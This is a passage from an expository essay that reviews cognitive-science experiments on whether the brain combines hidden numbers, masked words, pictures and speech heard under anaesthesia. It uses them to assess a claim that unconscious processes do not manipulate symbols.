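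Rating every trial might have distracted people from the main task, and it did slow them down. So Tal and Mudrik ran a second experiment with another 126 people, removing the ratings and copying the original design more closely. This time some people evidently saw something, because in a later test they chose the right word 58 per cent of the time even on trials that they rated as completely invisible. There was still no priming effect. This makes it hard to argue that the hidden word and digits were just too faint, though we cannot tell whether people failed to read the word, add the digits or hold on to the answer.

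### Two hidden numbers at once

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers*, tested something simpler than addition. People saw two numbers and said whether they were on the same side of 5, like 7 and 9, or on different sides, like 1 and 6. Before those numbers, a hidden pair appeared for 32 milliseconds. If the hidden pair affects the answer, the brain must have combined its two numbers somehow.

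The 21 people in the analysis answered more slowly when the hidden pair called for the same answer as the visible pair (688 milliseconds) than when it called for a different one (675 milliseconds), the opposite of the expected effect. Li and colleagues suggest that a hidden pair with the same relationship as the visible one holds people's attention for longer.

Another explanation does not require people to combine the hidden numbers. For example, people responded faster to the visible pair 7 and 9 after the hidden pair 1 and 6 than after the hidden pair 2 and 4. In the first case, 9 replaced 6, and both are larger than 5. In the second, 2 and 4 are smaller than 5, but the numbers that replaced them are larger. People in this experiment also responded faster when hidden and visible numbers were on the same side of 5. So each hidden number might have sped up or slowed down the response separately,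 as a single number does in the 1998 experiment.

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment to rule out this problem, replacing one of the hidden numbers with a meaningless pattern. They found no significant difference between changing sides at one position and changing at both. But this result is too weak to refute Claim 2, because the analysis included only 18 people and the data favoured "no difference" by only about three to one.

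### Could real effects be cancelling out?

Averaging across participants can cancel out real effects. If a hidden sum made half of the participants 15 milliseconds faster and the other half 15 milliseconds slower, the average effect would be zero even though every participant had processed the sum. This could happen, since hidden stimuli sometimes slow people down when they would be expected to help.

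Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, checked for this in 26 results from eight studies that had reported no effect on average. One of their tests repeatedly splits each person's trials at random into two halves. If a hidden stimulus always slows a particular person down, both halves will usually show the slowing, whereas random variation has no consistent direction. This test found individual effects in only 2 of the 26 cases, as did another test based on the size of each person's effect, regardless of direction. The same tests found individual effects in 62 and 69 per cent of 136 results from other areas of psychology where the average effect was also zero. Most of those effects concerned how confident people were in their answers, which one would expect to vary from person to person.

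Yaron and colleagues' analysis makes individual differences an unlikely explanation for the failed replications. It does not show directly that nobody in Tal and Mudrik's study added the digits, because none of the 26 effects came from the experiments on hidden sums. Yaron and colleagues also found that studies of this size would often miss such effects, though they calculated that they would have found more if even one-eighth of the 26 had been real.

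The brain can therefore reliably do only simple things with an unseen number. It can judge whether the number is larger or smaller than 5, and probably add or subtract two numbers. It can perhaps also retrieve a memorised answer, as in a 2009 study where a hidden 2 × 3 helped people name 6. None of these requires a sequence of steps, and each could rely on graded quantities or memory. The evidence for longer calculations is weak or has failed to replicate.

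This supports Claim 2, but only for numbers that people do not see. A hidden number produces a weak signal in the brain, which may fade before a second step can use it. A process that needs a strong signal could still be unconscious. For example, people hear the words of a sentence clearly but are unaware of how they work out who did what to whom.

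## Meaning and inference from words that are not consciously seen

Words may be a better place than sums to look for unconscious symbol manipulation. Most people find sums slow even when they can see the numbers, but a practised reader grasps the meaning of a common word at a glance and combines it with the words around it without noticing any steps. To test whether the brain can also combine words that are not consciously seen, researchers have hidden them with masking and continuous flash suppression, the same methods they used to hide numbers.

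### Single words

There is good evidence that the brain can process the meaning of a masked word. In *Subliminal Semantic Processing of Grasping Actions* (2026), people judged a type of grasp faster after a masked verb that matched it. Mismatched verbs also produced a larger N400. This negative swing in the brain's electrical activity peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word or picture and is larger when the item does not fit its context.

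*Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone* (2026) gives the usual explanation for how a masked word can leave a trace of its meaning without being consciously seen. Signals from the word sweep quickly through the visual areas and can reach regions that deal with words and meanings before the mask interferes. The mask then disrupts the back-and-forth signaling between areas that would have built a stable image.

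The evidence from continuous flash suppression is less consistent. Heyman and Moors (2014), in *Frequent Words Do Not Break Continuous Flash Suppression Differently from Infrequent or Nonexistent Words*, measured how long hidden words took to become visible. Real words became visible no sooner than invented ones, and common words no sooner than rare ones. The method did detect the well-known difference between upright and upside-down faces, so it was not simply insensitive.

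Ghio, Cassone and Tettamanti (2025), in *Unaware processing of words activates experience-derived information in conceptual-semantic brain networks*, scanned the brains of 21 Italian speakers while hiding words from their awareness for 1.6 seconds at a time. Some words named objects that people handle, such as tools, and others named emotions. They expected the object words to activate areas on the left side of the brain that help people recognise objects and plan how to use them. The word "hammer" lacks the long, thin shape that might cause a picture of a hammer to activate these areas.

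The object words activated these areas more than the emotion words did, and Ghio and colleagues report that this held for unseen words too. But their main test for an unconscious response compared a blank screen with the average over all levels of visibility, so a strong response to the visible words alone could have produced a positive result.

Ghio and colleagues also trained a program to recognise the type of word from the pattern of brain activity, which gives cleaner evidence. Using only the responses to hidden words, the program sorted the words into objects, pleasant emotions and unpleasant emotions with about 51 per cent accuracy in the few small patches of brain where it succeeded. Guessing would give 33 per cent, but the result passed only a lenient statistical test. Objects are also easier to picture than emotions, so the program may have detected the difference between concrete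 and abstract words. The study also relied on people's own ratings to decide which words were unseen.

These findings are compatible with Claim 2. If the unseen word "hammer" activates areas that help guide the hand, the brain has connected a word with experience, which it can do with graded activity. Symbol manipulation would require the brain to do something with the word, such as combine it with another.

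### Hidden sentences

Sklar and colleagues' paper on hidden equations also reported that people unconsciously understand sentences. The experimenters hid short Hebrew phrases with continuous flash suppression and measured how long each took to reach awareness. According to *Breaking continuous flash suppression*, a review of this method, "she ironed coffee" emerged sooner than "she drank coffee", although "ironed" and "coffee" are both ordinary words. Phrases with an unpleasant meaning, such as "eternal rest", also emerged sooner, although neither word is unpleasant by itself. The brain had apparently combined the words before the person saw them.

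These experiments mattered because Ran Hassin, the senior researcher on the project, had argued that unconscious processes can do whatever conscious ones can. Hesselmann and Moors (2015) point out in *Definitely maybe* that reading and effortful arithmetic are among the hardest tests of that idea.

Rabagliati and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of awareness for understanding language*, could not replicate the effect for sentences of four or five words, or even for two-word phrases. They concluded that understanding language may well require consciousness. The original findings also fit poorly with earlier work, in which unpleasant Chinese words took longer than neutral ones to reach awareness.

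The time a person takes to report a phrase includes the time after the phrase starts to become visible. Once people can make out part of it, an odd phrase may catch their attention or prompt a quicker response, so many researchers no longer accept such times as evidence of unconscious processing.

Brain imaging has not shown that the brain combines unseen words into a sentence's meaning. *Neural Correlates of Subliminal Language Processing* (Axelrod, Bar and colleagues, 2014) found that the brain responded differently to meaningful sentences and strings of non-words when both were hidden from awareness. But the brain could produce this difference by recognising the individual words without joining them.

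Even a successful replication would have been a weak counterexample to Claim 2. "Drank" and "coffee" often occur together, so a graded network could learn that "ironed" and "coffee" make an unusual pair, much as Smolensky's room network learned that ovens go with coffee pots. To show that the brain applies a rule, experimenters would need hidden sentences that differ only in who did what to whom, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

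### "Not good"

Two words are enough to test whether the unconscious brain applies a rule if one of them is "not", because "not" does the same job whatever adjective follows it. "Not good" is unpleasant only if the reader combines the two words. In 2014, Simon van Gaal and colleagues hid pairs made of "very" or "not" and an adjective. According to *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* (Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues, 2021), they reported that the hidden pairs produced an N400 effect similar to that of visible pairs. This is the best evidence in this area that the unconscious brain combines words.

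It is less clear what kind of combination this would be. *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024) reports that when people consciously read phrases like "not good", the brain weakens the representation of "good" rather than reversing it. If "good" is +8 on a scale from −10 to +10, "not good" might be +3, whereas logical negation, which turns a statement into its opposite, would make it −8. At first, people interpret the phrase as if it were positive. If "not" works the same way unconsciously, it reduces a quantity, which is a graded operation.

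The doubts about awareness tests for hidden numbers apply to hidden words too, as Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, a review of experiments on masked words and grammar.

### Objects and scenes

People learn to read late, so some researchers used pictures instead of words to test whether people can combine meanings unconsciously. In 2011 Liad Mudrik and colleagues reported that people unconsciously register whether an object belongs in its surroundings, as a saucepan belongs in a kitchen but not in a swimming pool. *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness* (Eriksson, Fontan and Pedale, 2020) describes two later attempts that failed to confirm this.

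In 2016 Pieter Moors and colleagues found that how long a hidden scene took to become visible was related to simple properties of the image. They found no sign that it mattered whether the object belonged in the scene. In 2018 Natalie Biderman and Mudrik herself asked people to judge whether the object in a visible scene belonged there. Showing them a hidden scene of the same kind beforehand did not help. Hirschhorn and colleagues, who include Mudrik, now think that combining an object with a scene requires consciousness. They also cite a brain-imaging experiment, *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes*.

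Mudrik's group then tried a simpler task. Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (2025), in *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, showed people two objects and asked whether they were related, like a camera and a tripod, or unrelated, like fireworks and chewing gum. Each pair came just after another pair. When people could see the earlier pair, they answered 164 milliseconds faster if both pairs were related or both were unrelated than if only one was related. When masks hid the earlier pair, the average times in these two cases were 1,415 and 1,414 milliseconds.

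Palgi and colleagues thought that response times might be too crude a measure, so they recorded the brain's electrical activity. Neither a first group of 24 people nor a second of 45 showed a difference between related and unrelated pairs when the pictures were hidden. Another 12 people saw the pictures for the same 30 milliseconds, but with a longer gap before the mask, and could usually make them out. Their brains showed a clear N400 effect. So 30 milliseconds was long enough for people to grasp the relation, provided that the mask did not follow too soon.

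### Short spans of space, time and meaning

Mudrik, Nathan Faivre and Christof Koch had earlier proposed the windows of integration hypothesis to reconcile the positive and negative findings. They suggested that the unconscious brain can combine items only if they are close together in space, time or meaning, while conscious processing can bridge larger gaps. Hirschhorn and colleagues checked the hypothesis against studies published since 2013.

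The evidence on space fits fairly well. Researchers measure distances in the visual field as angles, and a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees. Experimenters generally found that people combined items unconsciously when the items lay within about three degrees. Beyond four degrees the results were mixed, with one positive finding at more than twelve.

The effect of time is harder to assess. One experiment found signs in the brain that people combined hidden words over short gaps but not long ones. However, the longer sequences also gave people more words to combine. *Does Temporal Integration Occur for Unrecognizable Words in Visual Crowding?* (2016) noted that there was no evidence that people combine the meanings of unseen words shown one after another. But another study reported that hidden words affect the processing of grammar over 1.3 seconds. Hirschhorn and colleagues suggest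 that the brain can hold simple relations for longer than complex ones.

Most positive results on meaning involve only two items. For example, people processed "pear" and "orange" differently from "pear" and "hammer". In one experiment, people saw a shape that could be either a B or a 13. Hidden letters made them more likely to read it as a letter, and hidden numbers as a number, but it made no difference whether the hidden letters would have formed a word with the B. Riddles gave a similar result. Hidden words such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce" helped people find the word that goes with all three, "apple", but only when they worked out the answer step by step. The researchers concluded that each hidden word separately activated its own associations.

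The hypothesis is difficult to refute as it stands. There is no agreed measure of distance in meaning, and Hirschhorn and colleagues ranked the tasks by their own judgement of complexity. If an experiment finds no effect, a defender can say afterwards that the gap was too wide. Palgi and colleagues concede that their pictures, which spanned about seven degrees, may have been too far apart for an effect to appear.

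If the hypothesis is right, though, unconscious combination would not look like the use of a rule. A rule that joins a verb to its object works as well across six intervening words as across none. Graded signals would more likely produce an association that fades with distance. The unconscious brain may instead have a rule but lose the words before it can apply it.

### From a word to an inference

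Most experiments on this question differ both in how they hide the stimulus and in what people have to do with it. Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, kept the hiding method the same and changed only the decision. Forty native Polish speakers each made 60 decisions, 20 at each of three levels. The hidden word, which always completed a sentence, appeared for about 32 milliseconds on average between two strings of random capital letters.

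At the simplest level, the hidden word alone determines the answer. A person reads that they will learn whether Edward is clever or stupid, and that the question will be "Would you advise your friend to hire Edward?" The words "Edward is" then appear one at a time, followed by the hidden word. If it is "stupid", the right answer is no.

At the middle level, people have to compare the hidden word with a story. In one story, Mary wants to hire a physicist. The sentence "John is…" ends with a hidden "physicist" or "accountant", and the person says whether Mary should hire John. Neither job is good or bad in itself, and in another version Mary wants an accountant.

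At the most complex level, Mary wants someone with a science degree. The hidden word is still "physicist" or "accountant", but now it never matches the story. The person has to infer that John is a physicist, that physicists have science degrees, and that John therefore has what Mary wants.

People answered on a slider from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", and the researchers scored each answer by which side of the middle it fell on. Someone guessing would get 10 of the 20 decisions right on average.

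| Decision | Accuracy | Average number right out of 20 | How the data bear on an unconscious effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden word alone | 57.9% | 11.6 | 187 to 1 in favour |
| Hidden word and story | 54.2% | 10.8 | 8 to 1 in favour |
| Hidden word, story and inference | 52.3% | 10.5 | 2.3 to 1 against |

The last column compares how likely the data would be with and without an effect. When the final word was clearly visible, people were right 94 per cent of the time, so the hidden word had little influence even on the simplest decisions.

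The researchers adjusted the duration of the hidden word for each person, then tested whether people could tell a real word such as "lettuce" from an invented one such as "wradon". The average score was 51.1 per cent. They excluded nobody, which avoids the selection problem that Shanks described, but they did not ask people to rate what they had seen on each trial. In interviews afterwards, three people said they had read some of the hidden words. Only one of them wrote any down, listing two words that had not appeared.

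Remiszewski and colleagues do not claim to have found the point at which unconscious processing stops. A direct comparison of the middle and complex levels favoured no difference, by a ratio of between three and four to one. The simplest level was not only easier than the others but also had no story and used different words. The researchers call the evidence against an effect at the complex level only anecdotal, and suggest repeating the experiment with more people.

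There is also a simpler explanation for the middle level. People had just read "physicist" several times, in the story and in reminders, so their brains may have processed a hidden "physicist" more easily than a hidden "accountant". This may have nudged them towards yes without their needing to know what Mary wanted. Association might even have helped at the complex level, since "physicist" is closer in meaning to "science degree" than to "office work". A score well above chance there would therefore not have proved that anyone had unconsciously drawn an inference.

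### Why a null result is weak evidence of a limit

The low score at the complex level does not show that unconscious inference is impossible. If the meaning of a hidden word gets through on 16 per cent of trials and people guess on the rest, they will be right 58 per cent of the time. If comparing the word with the story then succeeds half of the time, the hidden word will help on 8 per cent of trials at the middle level, and accuracy will be 54 per cent. If the extra inference at the complex level also succeeds half of the time, the word will help on 4 per cent of trials there, and accuracy will be 52 per cent.

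These figures are almost the same as the real ones, but in this example people do make unconscious inferences. A conventional test on 40 people would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a true accuracy of 52 per cent. Raising that chance to about four in five would take roughly 200 people.

Eriksson and colleagues ask for two checks before treating a null result as a limit on unconscious processing. Experimenters should show that the brain registered the hidden items at some simpler level, since a mask may block everything, and that the same procedure detects the process when people are conscious of the items. Remiszewski and colleagues' experiment does well on both. Biderman and Mudrik's lacked a condition that could have shown simple unconscious processing of the scenes. Palgi and colleagues admit that their participants may not have unconsciously recognised even one object,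 in which case we can learn nothing about relations from the experiment.

Without the second check, an experiment by Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues might look like a counterexample to Claim 2. They showed people a barely visible square, then told them to report its position or to rotate that position mentally. People did better than chance even when they had not seen the square. The researchers concluded that the position had become conscious before people rotated it, partly because brain recordings showed no sign of unconscious rotation. Eriksson and colleagues reply that the recordings also showed no sign of rotation when people had seen the square.

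The method used to hide the words also affects the result. *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing* (2023) describes an emerging view that different methods stop processing of a stimulus at different stages. A method that leaves more of the signal intact might reveal unconscious combination of words where masking does not. Failures to find it therefore count against particular claims, such as Sklar and colleagues' claim about sentences, but only modestly support the universal claim that no unconscious process manipulates symbols.

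### Leaving a choice to unconscious thought

Research on unconscious thought avoids the problem of a weak signal because people see all the information clearly. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed that people choose better between complicated options if they stop thinking about them and do something else. According to his unconscious thought theory, unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought. If so, the unconscious brain could weigh dozens of facts against one another, which is much more than anyone has shown with hidden words.

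*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard experiment. People read 12 facts about each of four cars, such as "Nabusi has good mileage". Some then think about the cars for three minutes while others do a word-search puzzle, and everyone picks a car. The best car is the one with the most good features. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62 per cent of people who did a puzzle chose the best option, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought about it.

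Other laboratories got mixed results, and supporters listed the conditions under which the effect should be strongest. Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 students under those conditions. Each student chose a car and an apartment, one after thinking and the other after a puzzle. They chose the best option 61.9 per cent of the time after the puzzle and 58.2 per cent after thinking, a difference that was not statistically significant. For first choices alone, the figures were 55.2 and 55.6 per cent, and the data were about eight times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The researchers also compared 61 results from this kind of experiment and found that the significant advantages for distraction came from small studies. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) also found inconsistent results in attempts to show the effect in medical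 decisions.

Remiszewski and colleagues count their results as further evidence against the theory. The connection is loose, because their participants never consciously saw the crucial word, whereas Dijksterhuis's participants read every fact.

The puzzle may have left nothing for unconscious thought to do. Students who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, so many had probably settled on a favourite while still reading. The instructions asked them to form an impression of each option, and an impression can be a graded quantity that rises with each good feature and falls with each bad one. Even a reliable advantage for distraction would therefore not have shown that unconscious thought uses symbols.

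## Speech played to patients under general anaesthesia

Hidden words may be too faint for the brain to combine. General anaesthesia avoids this problem, because speech can be played to patients at full volume for many minutes. A negative result would not carry over to awake people, but if the anaesthetised brain applied rules of grammar, Claim 2 would be false.

### Recording during surgery

The most detailed recordings of this kind come from a team at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025) reported the first results in a preprint, *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, and Nature published a longer version in May 2026. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the temporal lobe, best known for its role in memory. The patients had drug-resistant epilepsy, and surgeons were about to remove part of a temporal lobe, including the hippocampus.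 They removed the outer part first, then paused for 30 minutes and inserted a Neuropixels probe, a thin needle with hundreds of recording sites, into the hippocampus before removing it.

The published study included seven patients, according to Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*. The other published counts below come from the *Peer Review File*, which contains the team's correspondence with Nature's referees. A "unit" is one neuron, or a few neighbouring neurons whose signals the software cannot separate.

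| | Preprint (2025) | Published version (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anaesthetised patients | 5 | 7 |
| Recordings during tones | 172 units in 3 patients | 172 units in 3 patients |
| Recordings during speech | 195 units in 2 patients | 375 units in 4 patients |
| Awake patients for comparison | None | 356 units in 10 patients |

Nature corrected the article in June 2026 and again on 1 September, with a second *Author Correction* (2026). The detailed figures in this section come from the preprint and the correspondence, which predate both corrections.

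The main anaesthetic was propofol. The patients remembered none of the sounds afterwards, but this does not prove that they experienced nothing. According to the review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, anaesthesia can disrupt the storage of memories, and a patient who does not move may still be having experiences. Some people dream under anaesthesia, and the review *Dreaming during anaesthesia* found only seven studies of what happens in the brain when they do. The patients were not awake, but the experiment cannot exclude a dream in which they heard the words.

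### A rare tone among common ones

In the simpler experiment, the team played 300 short tones, with one to three seconds between them. Each tone was either low or high, and one pitch made up 80 per cent of the sequence. For two of the three patients, the common and rare pitches swapped halfway through, so the team could distinguish units that responded more to rare tones from units that responded more to high ones.

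The team then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into categories, and tested it on trials it had not seen. Using the activity of the units, it correctly identified which of the two tones had played in about 65 per cent of trials. It correctly identified whether the tone was common or rare in only 51 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Using the fastest frequencies of the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of the many cells around the probe, it was right 53 per cent of the time. The result for units was statistically significant for the two patients together but not for one of them alone.

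Over about ten minutes, the classifier got better at picking out rare tones and worse at telling high tones from low ones. The preprint called this learning, but the referees objected. One pointed out that people can grasp the structure of such a sequence almost as soon as they hear the first rare tone, so a slow, steady change is an odd sign of learning. The depth of anaesthesia might have drifted instead, or the probe might have lost some neurons and picked up others.

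The team replied that learning is usually gradual and that its software had found no change in the recorded neurons. It had no record of the depth of anaesthesia, but the anaesthetist had kept it stable. The team still replaced "learning" in the title with "plasticity", which covers any lasting change in how neurons respond. The referee answered that changing the word did not rule out the other explanations. One of these was adaptation, in which neurons respond less and less to a repeated sound, and the team added it to the article's limitations. The responses changed, but we do not know whether the brain had learned anything about the sequence.

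Learning would not have required symbols in any case. The team trained a small artificial network, which used only graded activity, to tell two tones apart. The network's activity also came to differ between common and rare tones, although nobody had trained it to distinguish them.

### A change of sound and a break in a pattern

Adaptation makes experiments with rare tones hard to interpret. If the neurons that respond to the common tone have adapted, a rare tone will stand out just because it activates neurons that have not. In 2009, Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced the local-global test, which separates a change of sound from a break in a longer pattern.

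Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025) used a version of the local-global test with vowels in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*. People hear groups of five vowels that last less than a second in total. In some groups all five vowels are the same, and in others the fifth is different, which is the local change. One kind of group is common and the other rare, so a rare group breaks the global pattern.

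| Common group | Group now playing | Local change? | Global break? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ah ah ah ah ah | ah ah ah ah ah | No | No |
| ah ah ah ah ah | ah ah ah ah ee | Yes | Yes |
| ah ah ah ah ee | ah ah ah ah ee | Yes | No |
| ah ah ah ah ee | ah ah ah ah ah | No | Yes |

The last row is the most informative. Neuronal fatigue cannot explain a response to five identical vowels, because the fifth is the same sound as the fourth. The brain can detect that the group is unusual only if it has kept track of the preceding groups over many seconds.

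Nourski and colleagues recorded from electrodes in 11 people with epilepsy. Seven received dexmedetomidine, a sedative whose effects resemble deep sleep, and five were recorded during a daytime nap, including one who had also been sedated. Light sedation weakened the response to a local change and sharply reduced the response to a global break. Once people no longer responded when spoken to, the local response remained only in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that first analyses sound. During sleep, the local response was also limited to the auditory cortex, and the global response disappeared. They had earlier found much the same with propofol, which works on different receptors, so the pattern probably does not depend on the particular drug.

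Other research also suggests that the early response to sound is the most robust. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review, the auditory cortex responds strongly to sounds even in deep sleep, while signs of feedback from other areas weaken. One of Nature's referees noted that the brain also responds differently to rare tones than to common ones in coma, and counted such simple local responses among those that survive unconsciousness.

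The response that depends on a remembered pattern therefore disappears first, as we would expect from Claim 2. But awake participants had to press a button when the pattern broke, and unresponsive or sleeping people do not, so some of the decline may come from no longer doing the task. A memory of a pattern can also be graded, and if it is, its loss would not be evidence about symbols.

The Baylor result may be compatible with these findings, even though the hippocampus is far from the auditory cortex and responded to rare tones under propofol. The classifier was right only 51 or 53 per cent of the time, so the effect was very weak, and larger electrodes could easily miss it. The Baylor patients were also not played anything like the sounds in the last row of the table, so their response may have been of the simpler, local kind.

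### How the team tested for meaning and grammar

Some patients heard 10 to 20 minutes of podcast stories. The team marked the start and end of each word, then examined how each unit's firing related to the words.

Units fired more for common words than for rare ones. Common words tend to be short, but the relationship held when the team compared words of similar length. In the local field potential, the relationship was weak and reversed, with less activity for common words.

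To test whether firing reflected the words' meanings, the team used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from how people use words. Words with similar meanings have similar lists. The distance between "dog" and "cat" was 1.8, for example, and between "dog" and "pen" 2.5. For each unit, a simple model learned from nine-tenths of the words how firing depended on these numbers, then predicted the firing for the other tenth. In the preprint, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.46 with the real firing rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

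A model could predict a unit's firing without using meaning, because words such as "the" and "and" recur and the unit might respond to their sound. The team therefore repeated the test using each word only once. The correlation fell to 0.17, but 84 per cent of the units still showed the effect. This is the best evidence that meaning reached the hippocampus, because the model had to predict the response to one word from the responses to others. But the effect is small, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in firing.

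The team then sorted the words into 12 categories of meaning and 11 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. A classifier used the activity of all the units in a patient to decide whether a single word belonged to a given category. The team gave it equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy from units (preprint, 2 patients) | Best accuracy from field potentials (4 patients) | Guessing |
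| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category of meaning | 60.5% | 57.2% | 50% |
| Part of speech | 56.5% | 56.4% | 50% |

These figures are easy to overrate. If a category includes 50 of every 1,000 words, a classifier that is right about 60 per cent of members and 60 per cent of non-members would pick out 30 of the 50 members but also 380 other words. Only about 7 per cent of the words it picked would belong to the category. However, the hippocampus may hold more information than the classifier could find, because a probe samples only a tiny fraction of its neurons.

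In the preprint, 83 per cent of the units in one patient and 95 per cent in the other responded differently to nouns than to other words. Only about 5 per cent did so for verbs.

Finally, the team ran the embedding model again with the numbers for a neighbouring word instead of the current one. If firing during one word is related to the meaning of the next, the brain might be predicting it. Firing was related to the meanings of both past and future words, and the relationship faded quickly with distance. The team concluded that the hippocampus used recent speech to predict what was coming.

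A referee suspected that the result only reflected the similarity of neighbouring words. In "she poured a cup of coffee", "cup" and "coffee" are related, so a unit that responds to the meaning of "cup" will carry some information about "coffee" even if it has predicted nothing. The team accepted that this problem is unresolved and added a note that the result does not necessarily imply active prediction.

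The paper also added a measure of surprise, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to estimate how unlikely each word was given the words before it. Firing rose with surprise in 246 of the 375 units, though the average correlation was only 0.06. This makes it more likely that a word's context affected the response, but the team conceded that it does not prove prediction either. The published abstract still describes neurons as "predicting semantic information about upcoming words".

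### Few patients, awake patients and hidden regularities

The preprint's results on speech came from two people, which one referee considered far too few for such strong claims. The team added two more and reported that all the findings still held. Finding more patients would have been hard. According to the study's *Reporting Summary* (2026), the team invited every eligible patient over more than two years, and excluded one because of electrical noise. With four people, the team could not test whether the language-dominant side of the brain behaved differently from the other.

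The same referee wanted recordings from the same people awake. The team added ten awake patients who listened to the same podcasts, three of whom had also taken part under anaesthesia. The results were similar: surprise, for example, affected firing in 66 per cent of units under anaesthesia and 69 per cent in awake patients. In an earlier draft, the team had claimed that upcoming words were easier to decode under anaesthesia, which another referee saw as a warning sign. When the team compared the two groups word by word, the difference was not significant.

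This similarity may mean that the hippocampus processes speech in much the same way whether or not the person is conscious, or that these measures don't detect whatever consciousness changes. A referee pointed out that hippocampal neurons respond differently to images that awake people see and images hidden from them by flash suppression or masking, so consciousness makes a difference in the hippocampus, at least in vision.

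The referee also worried that the classifier might be detecting some regularity in speech unrelated to grammar, such as slightly longer pauses after nouns than after verbs. The data from awake patients, which the referee had asked for, do not settle this, because both groups heard the same podcasts and any regularity in the recordings would affect both. The test that used each word only once is a better answer, but it concerns meaning, not part of speech.

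Word length is a particular worry because, as the team told the referees, it had a very strong effect on firing in all four patients. Nouns are usually longer than words like "of" and "the", so a unit that responds to length will help a classifier pick out nouns. The team compared common and rare words of equal length. Doing the same for nouns and other words would show how much of the noun effect remains.

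Another complaint was that the effects were too small to see in the raw data. The team answered that averaging over repetitions, which normally makes small responses visible, would have mixed different contexts together, because each word in a story occurs in its own context. It also showed that the main results held at stricter statistical thresholds. All the referees were satisfied by the last round of review.

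### Reading a category and using it

Baylor College of Medicine's press release *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* suggests that understanding language does not require consciousness, but the experiment it describes tested a weaker claim. The stronger claim, if true, would cast serious doubt on Claim 2, because understanding a sentence is a leading candidate for symbol manipulation.

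The researchers and their software labelled the nouns, and the classifier detected an average difference between the brain recordings for those words and the recordings for others. A classifier given only the length and loudness of the words on the podcast would probably also beat chance, even though an audio file doesn't represent grammatical categories. Scientists can therefore decode grammatical category from a brain signal even if nothing in the brain uses that signal as a grammatical category.

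A listener who uses grammatical categories to apply a rule treats "bark" as a noun in "the bark was rough" and as a verb in "the dogs bark", and so expects different words to follow. McCoy and colleagues could test whether artificial networks use categories in this way by editing the networks' internal states. Nobody can edit the brain states of a patient under anaesthesia in this way, and the patient does not act on the sentence and cannot answer a question about it.

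The result is harder to interpret because the probe was in the hippocampus. One referee noted that people who lose the hippocampus on both sides do not usually develop a specific language problem. The team replied that people can also lose Broca's area, a region long associated with speech, without lasting trouble speaking, and that the hippocampus may help to bind meanings together. Whatever the hippocampus contributes to language, the words reached it through other areas, and the recordings do not show how those areas had already processed them.

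The evidence that the brain processes meaning under anaesthesia fits graded processing at least as well as symbol manipulation. Embeddings place words at continuous distances from one another, so units whose firing follows those distances carry a graded quantity. Even if the brain does predict upcoming words, it would not need rules over symbols to do so. Baylor compares the hippocampus to a large language model, and GPT-2, which the team used to measure surprise, predicts words with graded computation.

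The study does weaken a stronger view, that a word's meaning cannot get far into the brain without consciousness. It provides less evidence about Claim 1. The hippocampus is not dedicated to language, since it responded to tones as well as speech and also serves memory. But researchers could not give the anaesthetised patients a new task to test whether hippocampal processing could follow an instruction.

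Following a story involves more than registering its words. *The neural correlates of shared and individual experience* measured how similar brain activity was from person to person, comparing people who heard a story with people who rested, while they were awake, moderately sedated or deeply sedated. In two large brain networks, the story's effect on this similarity depended on the level of sedation. This does not identify which part of understanding is lost, and attention and memory also decline under sedation.

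A better test of Claim 2 would fit into the same half-hour pause in surgery. As with hidden words, it would need pairs of sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The team could train a classifier to identify who did the biting from the brain activity after the last word, then test it on sentences about nurses and burglars. Success would show that the anaesthetised brain keeps track of roles regardless of who fills them, which is one of the marks of symbol manipulation.

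## Grammar: rules that speakers follow but cannot state

A classifier could pick out nouns in the brain activity of anaesthetised patients, but nobody could check whether the patients' brains used the category. This is easy to check in people who are awake. They hear every word clearly, so a weak signal is not a problem, and they understand and produce sentences that nobody has said before. Memory for old answers, which allowed Logan's trainees to stop counting, is of limited help with a new sentence. People can rarely explain how they understand and produce new sentences, but if they do it by applying rules, Claim 2 is false.

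### "The man who is tall is happy"

An English speaker turns "The man is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front. The linguist Noam Chomsky asked what happens when a sentence contains "is" twice. Two rules give the same result for the short sentence but different results for a sentence with two.

| Rule | "The man is happy" | "The man who is tall is happy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the leftmost "is" | Is the man happy? | Is the man who tall is happy? |
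| Move the "is" that follows the subject | Is the man happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |

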